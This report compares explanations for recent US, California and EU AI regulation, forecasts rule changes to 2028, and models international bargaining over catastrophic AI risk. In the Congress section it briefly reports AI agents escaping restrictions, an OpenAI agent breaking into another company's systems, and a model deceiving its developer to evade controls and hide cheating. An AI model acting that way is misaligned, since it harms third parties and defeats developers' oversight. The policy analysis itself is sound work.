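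Suppose a flood has a 10 percent chance of happening each year and would cost $1 billion, while a catastrophe has a 0.1 percent chance and would cost $10 trillion. The catastrophe's expected cost is $10 billion a year, a hundred times that of the flood. But over a 30-year career, an official has a 96 percent chance of seeing at least one flood and only a 3 percent chance of seeing the catastrophe. A government that waits for incidents would prepare for the flood and ignore the catastrophe.

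Public pressure is unlikely to correct this. People often worry more than experts about risks they have recently experienced, but Wiener's 2016 article argues that they worry less than experts about rare catastrophes. It concludes that the best reason to act early on such risks is the inability to learn from experience, rather than scientific uncertainty. Wiener adds that governments still need careful analysis, because a badly chosen precaution could itself create a catastrophic risk.

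Smaller incidents can serve as the warning. Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, yet his government responded with plans for a regulator and criminal penalties. Governments may learn something about loss of control in the same way, from agents that escape their restrictions. But an engineered pandemic might have no harmless precursor. Borrowing would not help if the first disaster struck every country at once, because no government would have had time to learn from another.

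Governments can act without a disaster, however. The American duties of 2023 and the European duties of 2024 both preceded any AI catastrophe. The release of ChatGPT and public warnings from prominent scientists had already drawn attention to the danger. The American duties were probably easier for President Trump to revoke because no disaster had made voters attached to them, but the European duties have survived without one so far.

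## Four episodes that separate the explanations

The four explanations differ on four recent episodes: President Trump dropped the American AI duties, California rejected one frontier-model bill and adopted another a year later, the EU postponed some of its AI duties but not others, and members of Congress tried to write a national law.

### Washington, January 2025

If federal rules follow assessed risk, the revocation should have come after officials or scientists concluded that frontier models were less dangerous than they seemed in 2023. If interests explain it, the duties should have been expensive for influential companies or gotten in the way of a national goal. Public attitudes would explain the change if voters had wanted lighter rules, and institutions would explain it if a new president could easily remove the duties. If rules change in response to crises or by copying other governments,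 little should have changed, since there had been no AI disaster and no other government had just scrapped similar duties.

Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office, along with dozens of President Biden's other measures. Three days later he signed the replacement, ordering officials to review everything done under the old order and undo whatever conflicted with the goal of American dominance in AI.

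No official assessment published before the revocation had lowered its estimate of the risk, and the newest evidence suggested that the risk was rising. In December 2024 the American and British safety institutes published the results of joint tests of OpenAI's o1 model. The model solved 45 percent of a set of hacking problems, compared with 35 percent for the best earlier model they tested. The first full edition of the international safety report also described rising abilities, but it came out nine days after the revocation.

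The Republican platform had promised the revocation in July 2024, so any reassessment of risk that explained it must have come before that. The nearest candidate is the interim international report of May 2024, which recorded that experts disagreed about the gravest risks but did not dismiss those risks. Trump's officials may have read the same evidence differently, but they published no analysis, and without one their judgement is hard to distinguish from a political preference.

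The duties also placed little burden on developers, who mainly had to send reports. The Commerce Department never finished the rule that would have made the reports quarterly, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily agreed to let the government test their models. The interest-based view has stronger support if it focuses on national strategy, the stated purpose of the new order, and on investors such as Marc Andreessen, who had criticised Biden's AI policy when he endorsed Trump.

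The assessed-risk explanation therefore fails here. Public opinion does not explain the change either, because there is no sign that voters wanted weaker safety rules. Institutions explain why the change was easy, since one president can revoke another's executive order alone, but they do not explain why Trump wanted to revoke it. The crisis explanation also fails, because this large change came without any incident or foreign example.

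### California, 2024 to 2025

California hosts most of the leading American developers, so the interest-based view predicts that it would reject a safety law that was expensive for them and accept at most a cheap one. If rules follow assessed risk, the state should have rejected a bill while the evidence was thin and passed one at least as strict when the evidence improved. Public attitudes and institutions hardly changed between the two bills, so explanations based on them predict the same result both times. The crisis view predicts that a disaster, or a law elsewhere, changed the governor's mind.

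Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. *Empires of Exceptionalism*, a paper by Lee-Makiyama and Lozano for a Brussels trade think tank, describes SB 1047 as a safeguard against extreme harms, such as weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Over 10^26 operations; main duties only for companies with over $500 million in revenue |
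| Central duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Anthropic | Said the benefits probably outweighed the costs, after amendments | Endorsed it |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Did not endorse it; asked the state to accept compliance with federal or EU arrangements |
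| Meta | Opposed it | Called it a step in the right direction |
| Expert advice | Divided | A state panel recommended disclosure, incident reporting and outside checks |

Newsom's main stated objection to SB 1047 was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. That objection cannot explain why he accepted SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and puts its main duties on even fewer companies. The bills differ far more in what they require of developers. SB 1047 would have let the state sue a developer whose precautions were inadequate, while SB 53 does not set a standard for adequate precautions.

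Expert advice did change between 2024 and 2025. In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported SB 1047, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed it. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. After the veto, Newsom asked Li and two other scholars to lead a panel on frontier models. In June 2025 the panel's final report found that evidence of biological and chemical weapons risks and of loss of control had grown since its draft in March.

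A law did follow better evidence, as the assessed-risk view predicts, but it was weaker than the bill Newsom had rejected when the evidence was thinner. Defenders of this view could say that disclosure was a sensible first step while scientists were still learning how to measure the risks, but legislators were more lenient than the expert panel on independent checks. The panel had recommended such checks, and legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53 shortly before passing it.

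The interest-based view predicts the change in content. Company positions are weaker evidence for it, since a company may drop its opposition simply because legislators have removed what it opposed. The view also doesn't explain why California passed any law, when passing none would have cost the industry less. Federal decisions are part of the explanation. Trump had revoked the federal duties, which gave California a reason to act, and the Senate had refused to block state laws, which left it free to do so.

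Democrats held the governor's office and large majorities in the legislature in both years, so party control cannot explain the different results. Neither can an AI disaster, since none happened in between. Borrowing explains them better, because SB 53 required by law the safety plans that leading developers already published.

### Brussels, 2025 to 2026

The EU's 2026 amendment to the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk uses but left those for general-purpose models in force. If assessed risk had guided the EU, it would have delayed only the rules for uses that had turned out safer than expected. The delay would have an institutional explanation if the bodies that had to apply the rules were not ready.

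The interest-based view leads to two conflicting predictions. Pressure from European industry should bring relief for European companies, while pressure from Washington should bring relief for American developers, who bear most of the duties on general-purpose models. The crisis view predicts that the EU would tighten rules only on issues that a scandal had put in the news, as it did when it banned deepfake tools.

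The official reason for the delay was that technical standards were missing. The AI Act states high-risk duties in general terms, and European standards bodies were supposed to turn them into procedures that companies could follow, but they missed their April 2025 deadline. Developers of general-purpose models did not have this problem because they could use the code of practice. The missing standards therefore explain why the high-risk duties were delayed and the duties for general-purpose models were not.

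They explain its timing less well. In early July 2025, when the standards were already late, a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause. The Commission proposed one in November. By then the deadline was only nine months away, and that may be enough to explain the change, but industry had also been pressing for a delay. In July, the chiefs of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause.

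The final law also gave companies more relief than the missing standards justified. The Commission had proposed starting the duties once standards or similar guidance were available, or by final dates at the latest. Parliament and the member states kept only the final dates, so the delay will last even if the standards arrive early. Companies can plan around a fixed date, which is a fair reason to prefer one. But late standards don't justify the law's exemption for systems already on the market, which lasts as long as their design stays the same.

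Competitiveness explains these extra concessions better. Raposo (2026) notes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that talk of "simplification" and "protecting Europe's competitiveness" surrounded the law. But Raposo, a law professor who thinks the AI Act regulates too much, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU mainly gained time. If competitiveness had been the main aim, the EU would probably have cut more of the duties themselves.

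American pressure is the weakest of the three reasons. In the spring of 2025, the US government objected to the draft code of practice for general-purpose models, and that August Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. Yet the EU kept the duties the US government disliked most, and the Commission's power to fine companies that break them took effect on schedule. American pressure could still make the Commission reluctant to use that power.

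Protectionism could explain part of the outcome, since European manufacturers got more time while American developers did not. Lee-Makiyama and Lozano say that slowing AI development until Europe can catch up is a "well-known motive" of EU planners. But the European companies that asked for a pause also wanted it to cover general-purpose models, which Mistral builds, and the EU refused to include them.

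The EU probably delayed some duties mainly because standards were missing, and made the delay more generous because of concerns about competitiveness. Assessed risk doesn't explain the delay, but it does fit the duties the EU kept, because evidence of danger from the most capable models was growing.

### Congress, 2026

The assessed-risk explanation predicts that members of Congress would propose stricter duties once they learned that models had become more dangerous. The interest-based explanation predicts that they would try to override state laws and impose as few federal duties as possible in return. The institutional explanation predicts deadlock, because most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate and neither party had that many, though an election might change what the majority proposes. If crises and borrowing explain the rules, proposals should follow publicised incidents and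 reuse existing laws.

The first episode is the attempt to override state AI laws. Republican lawmakers were again promoting preemption in November 2025, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Trump called for a single national framework in an executive order that December, and Senator Marsha Blackburn later drafted a bill to put it into law, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

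Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, according to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. She wrote that her reason was Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities that Anthropic had announced in April 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Republican lawmakers renew their push for preemption |
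| April 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos |
| 2 June | Trump signs the order on voluntary testing |
| 4 June | Obernolte and Trahan publish their draft |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts Anthropic's Fable 5 model |
| 16 June | More than 200 state legislators object to preemption |
| July | An OpenAI agent breaks into another company's systems |
| 23 July | Obernolte and Trahan introduce a revised bill |
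| 11 September | Reuters reports the terms of a Senate draft |
| 24 September | Newspapers cover the Medicare breach in Australia |
| 3 November | Democrats win both chambers in the midterm elections |
| November | New House plans would preserve stronger state laws |

The June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would have made large frontier developers hire licensed auditors every six months. The auditors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This test is similar to the comparison of benefits and costs described earlier, but the draft gave no number for an acceptable risk. CAISI, the government's testing centre, would license the auditors. Its budget would rise from $15 million to $100 million a year, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*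 (2026).

In return, states would have lost the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said the draft would turn the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois into national standards and override a California law on disclosing training data. States could still regulate how people use AI. Bullock, who works on AI safety law, thought courts would probably read the clause more broadly. He considered the draft the best federal framework so far but harmful overall as written.

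Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, was blunter, calling preemption a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Opposition also crossed party lines. The state legislators who objected included 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

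The revised bill, called the FRONTIER Act, narrowed preemption to catastrophic-risk rules on publishing safety information, outside audits and incident reports. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, it would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, and the government would have to justify the order if the developer challenged it. But the bill was less strict than the June draft about which companies needed continuous outside assessment. It covered only those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending, while the June draft had set the line at $500 million in revenue.

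The Senate draft would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of unsafe models, and companies could appeal to a federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, attributes these terms to aides and others close to the talks. The negotiators, Senate Republican leader John Thune, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had published no text by mid-September.

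#### Capabilities, incidents or the election?

New capabilities are the explanation that best fits the timing. In 2025, before Mythos, Obernolte supported preemption with almost no federal duties. After Mythos, he agreed to audits and incident reports in exchange for preemption. He still wanted to override state laws, but he was willing to concede more to do it.

Trahan's stated motive would be weak evidence alone, because politicians prefer to give respectable reasons for what they do. But at about the same time, the White House, which had dismissed such risks for months, ordered voluntary testing of hacking abilities. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, showed no such change in public. The first news about Mythos also came from its developer, which campaigns for regulation, so this episode does not clearly show governments following an independent assessment.

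Mythos explains the timing of the House draft better than its contents. The model's most alarming ability was hacking, yet the draft also covered biological weapons and loss of control. Bullock found that parts of the draft copied California's SB 53 almost word for word, so the sponsors apparently responded to a new danger by borrowing from an existing law.

Incidents are a weaker explanation. The restriction on Fable 5 came eight days after the June draft, so it could have influenced only the revised July bill, and it plausibly did. The Commerce Department had used export controls to bar foreigners from the model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from the public. Under the July bill, federal officials could restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's own emergency procedure. That looks like an attempt to replace an improvised power with one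 that has deadlines and a right to a hearing.

The OpenAI break-in that July came late in the seven weeks of revision. The July bill adds a kind of incident that developers must report, in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls. SB 53 had already included almost the same definition in 2025, so borrowing explains the addition without the break-in, although the definition also seems to fit an agent that tried to hide its cheating. Some supporters cited recent misbehaviour by AI models when they praised the bill, in statements that Trahan's office selected for *What They're Saying*. The Medicare breach can be ruled out as an influence because newspapers covered it only after the Senate terms were known.

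The midterms came after all three proposals, but they may have contributed to the deadlock because politicians plan for elections. Axios noted in June that a Democratic House would probably prefer its own party's framework to Trahan's deal, which gave Democrats a reason to wait. The midterms cannot have started the retreat from broad preemption, which had begun by July. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, dropped its opposition after that revision, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

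The election is a more likely reason for the November plans to preserve stronger state laws. Democrats can change the bill because they won, whether or not AI helped them win. *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) argues that voters backed AI guardrails, but Trahan has an interest in saying so, and Smith notes that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign.

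None of these proposals had become law by early December. LegiScan's legislative record, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed that by 9 September the House bill had only been referred to two committees, on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse. The deadlock fits the institutional view. The episode as a whole tests which bills politicians were willing to propose, which is easier than passing them.

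### How far four chosen cases can go

Like Vogel's examples, these episodes are open to the objection that the choice of cases can determine the conclusion. The crisis view would look much stronger if Australia's new regulator and Europe's deepfake ban replaced Washington and Brussels.

Three of the four episodes are American, and all four are prominent because somebody changed a rule or tried to. This selection leaves out cases where the assessed risk rose but the rules stayed the same, as with Britain's lack of a frontier-model law, and including more of them would count against the assessed-risk view. The episodes also provide less evidence than four separate cases would, because they influenced one another. Washington's retreat encouraged California to act, and Congress then took wording from California's law.

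Even if the four episodes were unrelated, an explanation could easily fit most of them by luck. Suppose each of the four explanations had a 50 percent chance of being right about each episode. Any one of them would then have a 5/16, or 31 percent, chance of being right about at least three. If their successes were independent, the chance that at least one explanation would do that well is 1 − (11/16)^4, or about 78 percent. A good record on these episodes is therefore weak support for any general theory, especially when the person deriving the predictions already knows what happened.

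Researchers could do better by randomly sampling combinations of country, hazard and year, so that the sample includes years without a new rule. They would record the risk assessments and industry positions before looking at the laws. Single episodes are more useful for ruling out particular causes, because an event cannot cause a decision made before anyone knew of or expected the event.

| Explanation | Washington, 2025 | California, 2024–25 | Brussels, 2025–26 | Congress, 2026 |
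|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed risk | Failed: no official assessment had fallen | Partly right: evidence grew and a law passed, but a weaker one | Failed for the postponed duties; fits those kept | Right about timing: stricter proposals followed Mythos |
| Industry and national interests | Partly right: the order served a national strategy but saved developers little | Right about the weaker content; does not explain why a law passed | Partly right: industry won extra concessions, but American pressure failed | Right about preemption; wrong about the stricter duties |
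| Public attitudes and institutions | Attitudes failed; institutions explain how easily the duties fell | Failed: neither changed much between the bills | Right about institutions: standards were late | Right about deadlock, and probably about the November plans |
| Crises and borrowing | Failed: no crisis and no foreign example | Crises failed; borrowing was right | Right about the deepfake ban only | Borrowing was right; the role of incidents is uncertain |

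## What the explanations predict for AI rules to 2028

Fitting an explanation to a past episode is easier than saying in advance which AI rules will change by the end of 2028 and which outcomes would count against each explanation.

### How often the stricter side changes

Hammitt and colleagues scored 100 hazards over 35 years. The two sides' relative strictness changed at least once on 47 of them: 6 reversed, 9 converged, 20 diverged from parity and 12 followed more complex patterns.

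If the rate is steady, that implies about a 3.6 percent chance that a given risk will change in any two years, or just over 4 percent if the 12 risks without information are excluded. A forecaster with no other information should predict that the side that is stricter today will still be stricter in 2028.

AI rules have changed much faster. Between the end of 2023 and December 2026, the rules changed for six of the twelve AI hazards scored earlier. At that pace, the chance that the rules for a given hazard change within two years is 37 percent (1 − 0.5^(2/3)).

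That is probably too high for the next two years, because four of the six changes came from the AI Act and the EU is unlikely to pass another law that broad by 2028. Counting the Act once leaves three changes: the Act, the ban on deepfake tools and California's chatbot law. The two-year chance is then 1 − 0.75^(2/3), or about 17 percent. Because this estimate is based on only three events, the true rate could easily be half or double that.

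### What each explanation predicts

The predictions below assume that official assessors keep finding AI models more capable of causing harm.

| Hazard | Assessed risk | Industry and national interests | Attitudes and institutions | Crises and borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-model catastrophe | All three add duties, including a binding federal one in the US | EU eases duties if European developers ask; US trades light duties for an override of state laws; China avoids slowing its developers | EU duties stay; Congress deadlocks and states act; China acts fast, mainly on content | EU and China change little without an incident; US acts after one and copies California's wording |
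| Hiring discrimination | EU starts on time; US states tighten where studies find bias; China does little | EU delays again; Congress overrides state laws; China does little | EU starts if standards are ready; US states and courts decide; China waits for its leaders to make it a priority | EU keeps its dates; US states tighten after a scandal; China does little without one |
| Police facial recognition | All three allow more use if tests show fewer errors | EU police stretch the exceptions; US sets no national limit; China expands use | EU ban stays; US stays a patchwork; Chinese police stay lightly constrained | An attack widens the EU's exceptions; a wrongful arrest brings a US state ban; China changes little |
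| Chatbots and minors | All three tighten as evidence of harm grows | EU is strict on mostly foreign products; US passes weak national rules; China polices content but spares its developers | EU countries act one by one; Congress finds a bipartisan deal; China acts by decree | All three tighten after cases in the news; EU countries copy California |
| Unlabelled AI content | All three tighten as fakes get harder to spot | EU gives its companies relief; US leaves labels to companies; China tightens to control public debate | EU rule stays; free-speech law keeps US duties narrow; China enforces centrally | EU and US tighten after a fake disrupts an election; all three adopt similar marks |
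| Foreign acquisition of AI technology | All three tighten as models gain military value | US blocks rivals but lets chipmakers sell older products; China retaliates; EU stays mild to attract investment | US rules swing with the president; EU moves slowly; China acts by decree | All three tighten after a theft or a rival's new restriction |

The probabilities in the next table are this report's own judgements. Each is the 17 percent rate adjusted for pending bills, deadlines and the strength of the evidence for the current score.

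| Hazard | Stricter side now | Chance it is still stricter at the end of 2028 | A specific event by then | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-model catastrophe | Europe | 70% | A US federal law or order makes developers test for or reduce catastrophic risks | 40% |
| Hiring discrimination | Europe | 90% | The EU's duties start on 2 December 2027 | 70% |
| Police facial recognition | United States | 80% | The EU widens the exceptions to its ban | 10% |
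| Chatbots and minors | United States | 75% | Congress passes a law on the subject | 45% |
| Unlabelled AI content | Europe | 85% | Congress requires labels | 15% |
| Foreign acquisition of AI technology | United States | 85% | China restricts exports of more AI technologies | 90% |

These figures imply that the stricter side will change on about one of the six hazards.

The forecast for frontier-model rules depends mostly on Washington. President Trump stays in office until 20 January 2029, so he can veto bills throughout the period, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. Before the midterms, he said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute,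 presents the veto as an opportunity for light-touch rules.

Democrats could get around a veto threat by putting AI rules into bills that Congress must pass every year, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Trahan plans one bill requiring independent experts to evaluate leading models and another on companies' liability for harm. Some Republicans also negotiated over binding duties before the election. These are reasons to put the chance of a federal duty at 40 percent.

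If one passes, it might have a 60 percent chance of matching or exceeding Europe's rule, which gives a 24 percent chance that Europe loses its lead that way. The possibility of a European retreat or a much stronger state law adds perhaps 6 percentage points.

Europe is very likely to remain stricter on hiring because its law has already been enacted, but the date the hiring rules take effect is less certain. A timeline by the European Parliament's research service, based on its own and European Commission data, shows that only one of the awaited technical standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the same deadline covers biometrics, education and migration. A delay for hiring software would therefore probably extend to those areas too.

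The last postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley, six days before the duties were due and eight months after the Commission proposed it. If another delay took as long, the Commission would have to propose it by about April 2027. If it hasn't done so by then, the chance that the duties start on time should rise well above 70 percent.

On facial recognition, the American lead depends on Vermont, so one repeal there or one stricter law in an EU country could end it.

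California's chatbot law is less likely than most state AI laws to face a federal challenge. State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* explains that Trump's December 2025 order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court but exempted those on child safety. It names Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and California's on frontier models as likelier targets. A stricter law in a European country is a bigger threat to the American lead than a federal challenge.

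The last two forecasts are based mostly on policy being slow to change. Free-speech law makes a broad American labelling requirement unlikely. Both parties in Washington treat Chinese access to AI technology as a security problem, though a president can loosen chip controls without Congress.

### Dated tests

| Date | Event | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | Whether the Justice Department sues |
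| 3 January 2027 | The new US Congress meets | Whether any Republicans back binding duties |
| April 2027 | French presidential election | Whether the winner asks the EU to cut duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2027 | Each EU country should have a regulatory sandbox running | Whether national authorities are ready |
| October 2027 and September 2028 | California's governor finishes signing or vetoing the year's bills | Whether the state adds audits |
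| 2 December 2027 | EU duties start for hiring, biometrics and other listed uses | Another delay, and the reason for it |
| 2 August 2028 | EU duties start for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | The same |
| About September 2028 | China's new legislature publishes its five-year list of planned laws, if it keeps to past practice | Whether a general AI law is on it |
| 7 November 2028 | US presidential and congressional elections | Whether AI decides votes; the winners take office after the forecast period |

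The two EU deadlines affect only the version of the scores that uses application dates, where hiring and medical AI are currently ties.

### Outcomes that would count against each explanation

Either industry pressure or unprepared institutions could explain the EU's first postponement. The December 2027 deadline could distinguish the two explanations. If the standards are ready and the EU delays anyway, industry pressure is the likelier reason and the institutional explanation fails. If the standards are late and the duties still start on time, that would count against both explanations. A delay while the standards are still missing would do little to distinguish the explanations, because companies and unprepared authorities would both have wanted it.

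The assessed-risk view would be hard to defend if official tests kept showing greater danger and the US government still had not imposed a binding duty by the end of 2028. Another EU delay to its rules on hiring software, without evidence that the software had become safer, would also count against this view.

A federal law that imposed costly duties on American developers and left state laws in force would be strong evidence against the interest-based view. Whether Trump signed it or Congress overrode his veto, the law would also count against the institutional view, which predicts deadlock under divided government. Public attitudes would look unimportant if AI became a leading issue for American voters but federal rules stayed light.

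To test the crisis view, one could define a crisis as an incident in which a frontier model causes deaths or at least $500 million in damage, the amount California's vetoed bill used for cyberattacks. The view would be weaker if such an incident did not lead to a stricter rule on that hazard within 18 months in the country it harmed. It would also be weaker if a major new duty passed that followed no incident and was not modeled on an earlier law or company policy.

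### What other forecasters expected

Most published forecasts concern the United States and predate the midterms. In July 2026, 820 people on the public forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a federal AI safety statute or executive order in 2026 at 21 percent (*Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*). BetaPoly's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* (2025), which copies prices from the betting site Polymarket, showed 27 percent in May. Only a signed law would qualify for that question, but the law could place almost any limit on how companies train or use AI. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* stood at 24 percent in March.

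Congress had passed no such law by early December. The forecasts may still have been reasonable, because events with a one-in-four chance usually do not happen.

Metaculus also has a question similar to the one given a 40 percent chance above: whether a federal law, regulation or order will mandate safety checks on AI models before 20 January 2029. The community prediction was 35 percent in August 2025, according to *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (Metaculus, 2025). By October it had fallen to 25 percent, according to a list beside the question *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023). Both figures predate Mythos, the bipartisan bills and the Democratic victory, which justify a higher forecast now.

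The July forecast of 21 percent covered only the remaining half-year. The same chance in each of the four half-years of 2027 and 2028 would give a total of 61 percent. That is too high, because Trump now has a partisan reason to veto bills he might have signed from a Republican Congress. Voluntary testing may also reduce the pressure for a mandate. Octagon AI's *Will Trump order pre-release federal review of AI models?* attributes an 18-point fall in May 2026 in a market on that question to news that three companies had agreed to voluntary tests.

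Experts were more pessimistic than these markets, at least early in 2025. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* describes three rounds of questions to 24 American specialists, who grew more sceptical over the three rounds. The study found comprehensive federal action unlikely in the near term. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's final crowd forecast put the chance of substantive federal regulation before 2026 at 1 percent, and none came.

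Forecasters also thought Congress was more likely to regulate some AI hazards than others. In April 2025, traders in Manifold's prediction market *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law* put the chance of restrictions on pornographic deepfakes by January 2027 at 75 percent and the chance of limits on the largest models at 13 percent. Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which covers such deepfakes, that spring and has not limited large models. This supports giving a law on chatbots and minors somewhat better odds than one on catastrophic risk, although the market had only 18 traders.

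Congress seems to have about a 20 percent chance of overriding California's frontier AI law, SB 53, by the end of 2028. The Carnegie Endowment found that Congress does not usually override state laws without a federal replacement, and that major preemption laws have typically been bipartisan. LawAI, a legal research institute, judged before the midterms that the push for preemption would most likely produce nothing. No prediction market gives a useful estimate. Manifold's *Will federal legislation pre-empt CA SB 53 by Nov 2028?* showed 50 percent, but only one person had traded.

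### What could upset the forecasts

A large AI incident could change the odds more than any election in this period. If an incident that meets the threshold above has a 30 percent chance of happening by the end of 2028, and the chance of a binding federal duty is 70 percent after one and 27 percent without one, the overall chance of a duty is about 40 percent, as in the table. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition.

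A crisis can also disrupt other legislative work. Covid interrupted Congress's work on the annual defence bill in 2020, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The bill later included pandemic supply-chain policy and a law setting up a national AI initiative. An AI disaster might similarly lead to a law within months, with unrelated AI provisions attached.

People may also blame AI for events it did not cause. Giella reports that outages in November 2026, which disrupted flights, banking and email, increased concern about AI, although the Trump administration insisted they were not linked. Legislators could respond to that concern before investigators finish, or drop a bill if investigators find that AI was not the cause.

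A sharp rise in capability might tighten rules even without a disaster, as Mythos seems to have done for the House draft. But a government that saw a new model mainly as a military asset might restrict who can obtain it and leave its safety to the developer. The American lead in rules on foreign acquisition would then grow, while the rules on catastrophic accidents would change little.

Either shock could affect several hazards at once. One federal law could cover frontier models, chatbots and labels, just as the AI Act changed four scores. If the six forecasts were independent, the chance that the stricter side would stay the same on all of them would be about 27 percent. Because one event could change several of them, the chance of no change is higher than that, and several changes at once are also more likely than if the forecasts were independent.

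## What this implies for agreement on catastrophic AI risks

If Congress makes American developers test their models for catastrophic risks, people in Kenya and Japan will be safer too, but no member of Congress answers to them. Their added safety is a spillover, a benefit or harm that a rule has for people outside the jurisdiction that made it. Rules on hiring software have small spillovers. When a country's rule helps prevent an engineered pandemic or a model escaping control, most of the benefit may go to other countries, so governments that count only their own gains will take too little precaution.

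### What would change Country A's mind

Country A in the opening example, which hosts the developers, declined a safety rule that would cost it $3 billion a year and save it an expected $1 billion. Suppose the rule also gives three other countries $1 billion each. The total benefit is then $4 billion, so the rule is worth having, but A still declines because it receives only a quarter of the benefit.

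In general, a country with cost C and benefit b adopts a rule by itself if b > C. If the benefits to all countries together exceed C but b does not, the others can pay the country an amount T, where

C − b < T < total benefit to the others

Here T has to be between $2 billion and $3 billion. If the other three countries pay $0.8 billion each, A receives $2.4 billion and ends up $0.4 billion ahead, while each of the others gains $0.2 billion.

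| What changes | A's yearly gain from adopting instead of declining |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −$2bn |
| New evidence raises A's estimate of the probability from 1 to 4 percent | +$1bn |
| The others pay A $2.4bn | +$0.4bn |
| The others will impose trade losses of $2.5bn on A if it declines | +$0.5bn |
| Rival countries adopt the same rule, so A loses less business and its cost falls to $0.8bn | +$0.2bn |

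If a country declines to join an agreement on catastrophic AI risks, the right remedy depends on its reason. If its officials think the danger is smaller than other governments do, shared scientific evidence could change their decision. If they already accept the other governments' estimate, another scientific report will not help, and the other countries have to change what it gains or loses by joining.

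One weakness of payments is that a country may refuse to contribute if it expects the others to cover its share. This is less likely with only three payers, because each knows that the deal will fail if it refuses. The other two would have to hand over their entire benefit to persuade A. But if ten countries each gained $1 billion, any one of them could refuse and hope that the rest would pay.

The other weakness is that A's government may be exaggerating its costs. In the earlier version where it weighted its companies' profits four times as heavily as other losses, the rule really cost A only $0.9 billion, less than its benefit. Paying the government $2 billion would then reward it for listening to lobbyists. Compensating the companies instead would take just over $0.5 billion, because the government counts each dollar of restored profit as four.

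Verification becomes important when several countries host developers. Suppose all four do, and each country's rule costs it $3 billion a year and gives every country, itself included, $1 billion a year. If all four adopt the rule, each receives $4 billion in benefits and is $1 billion better off. But a country that secretly drops its rule still receives $3 billion from the others' rules and pays nothing, so it gains an extra $2 billion a year until it is caught. If discovery ends the agreement, the country loses the $1 billion a year it gained from cooperating, which would offset one year of cheating after two years, but five years of cheating only after ten.

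### If institutions or crises are the obstacle

Where domestic institutions are the obstacle, an agreement needs a different legal form. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. A president can sign a political declaration without the Senate, but the next president can drop it as easily as Trump dropped the 2023 order. Negotiators could instead agree on a result, such as independent tests before release, and let each government use its own powers to achieve it. China could issue a measure through its internet regulator, the EU could rely on the AI Act, and Congress could add the requirement to an annual bill. The public would probably accept this, since people in most of the countries surveyed did not object to international rules.

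If governments mainly respond to crises, diplomats should draft an agreement before the next one and share incident reports so that a near miss in one country can influence the others. Governments would still need to agree on some duties in advance, because the worst disasters may come without warning.

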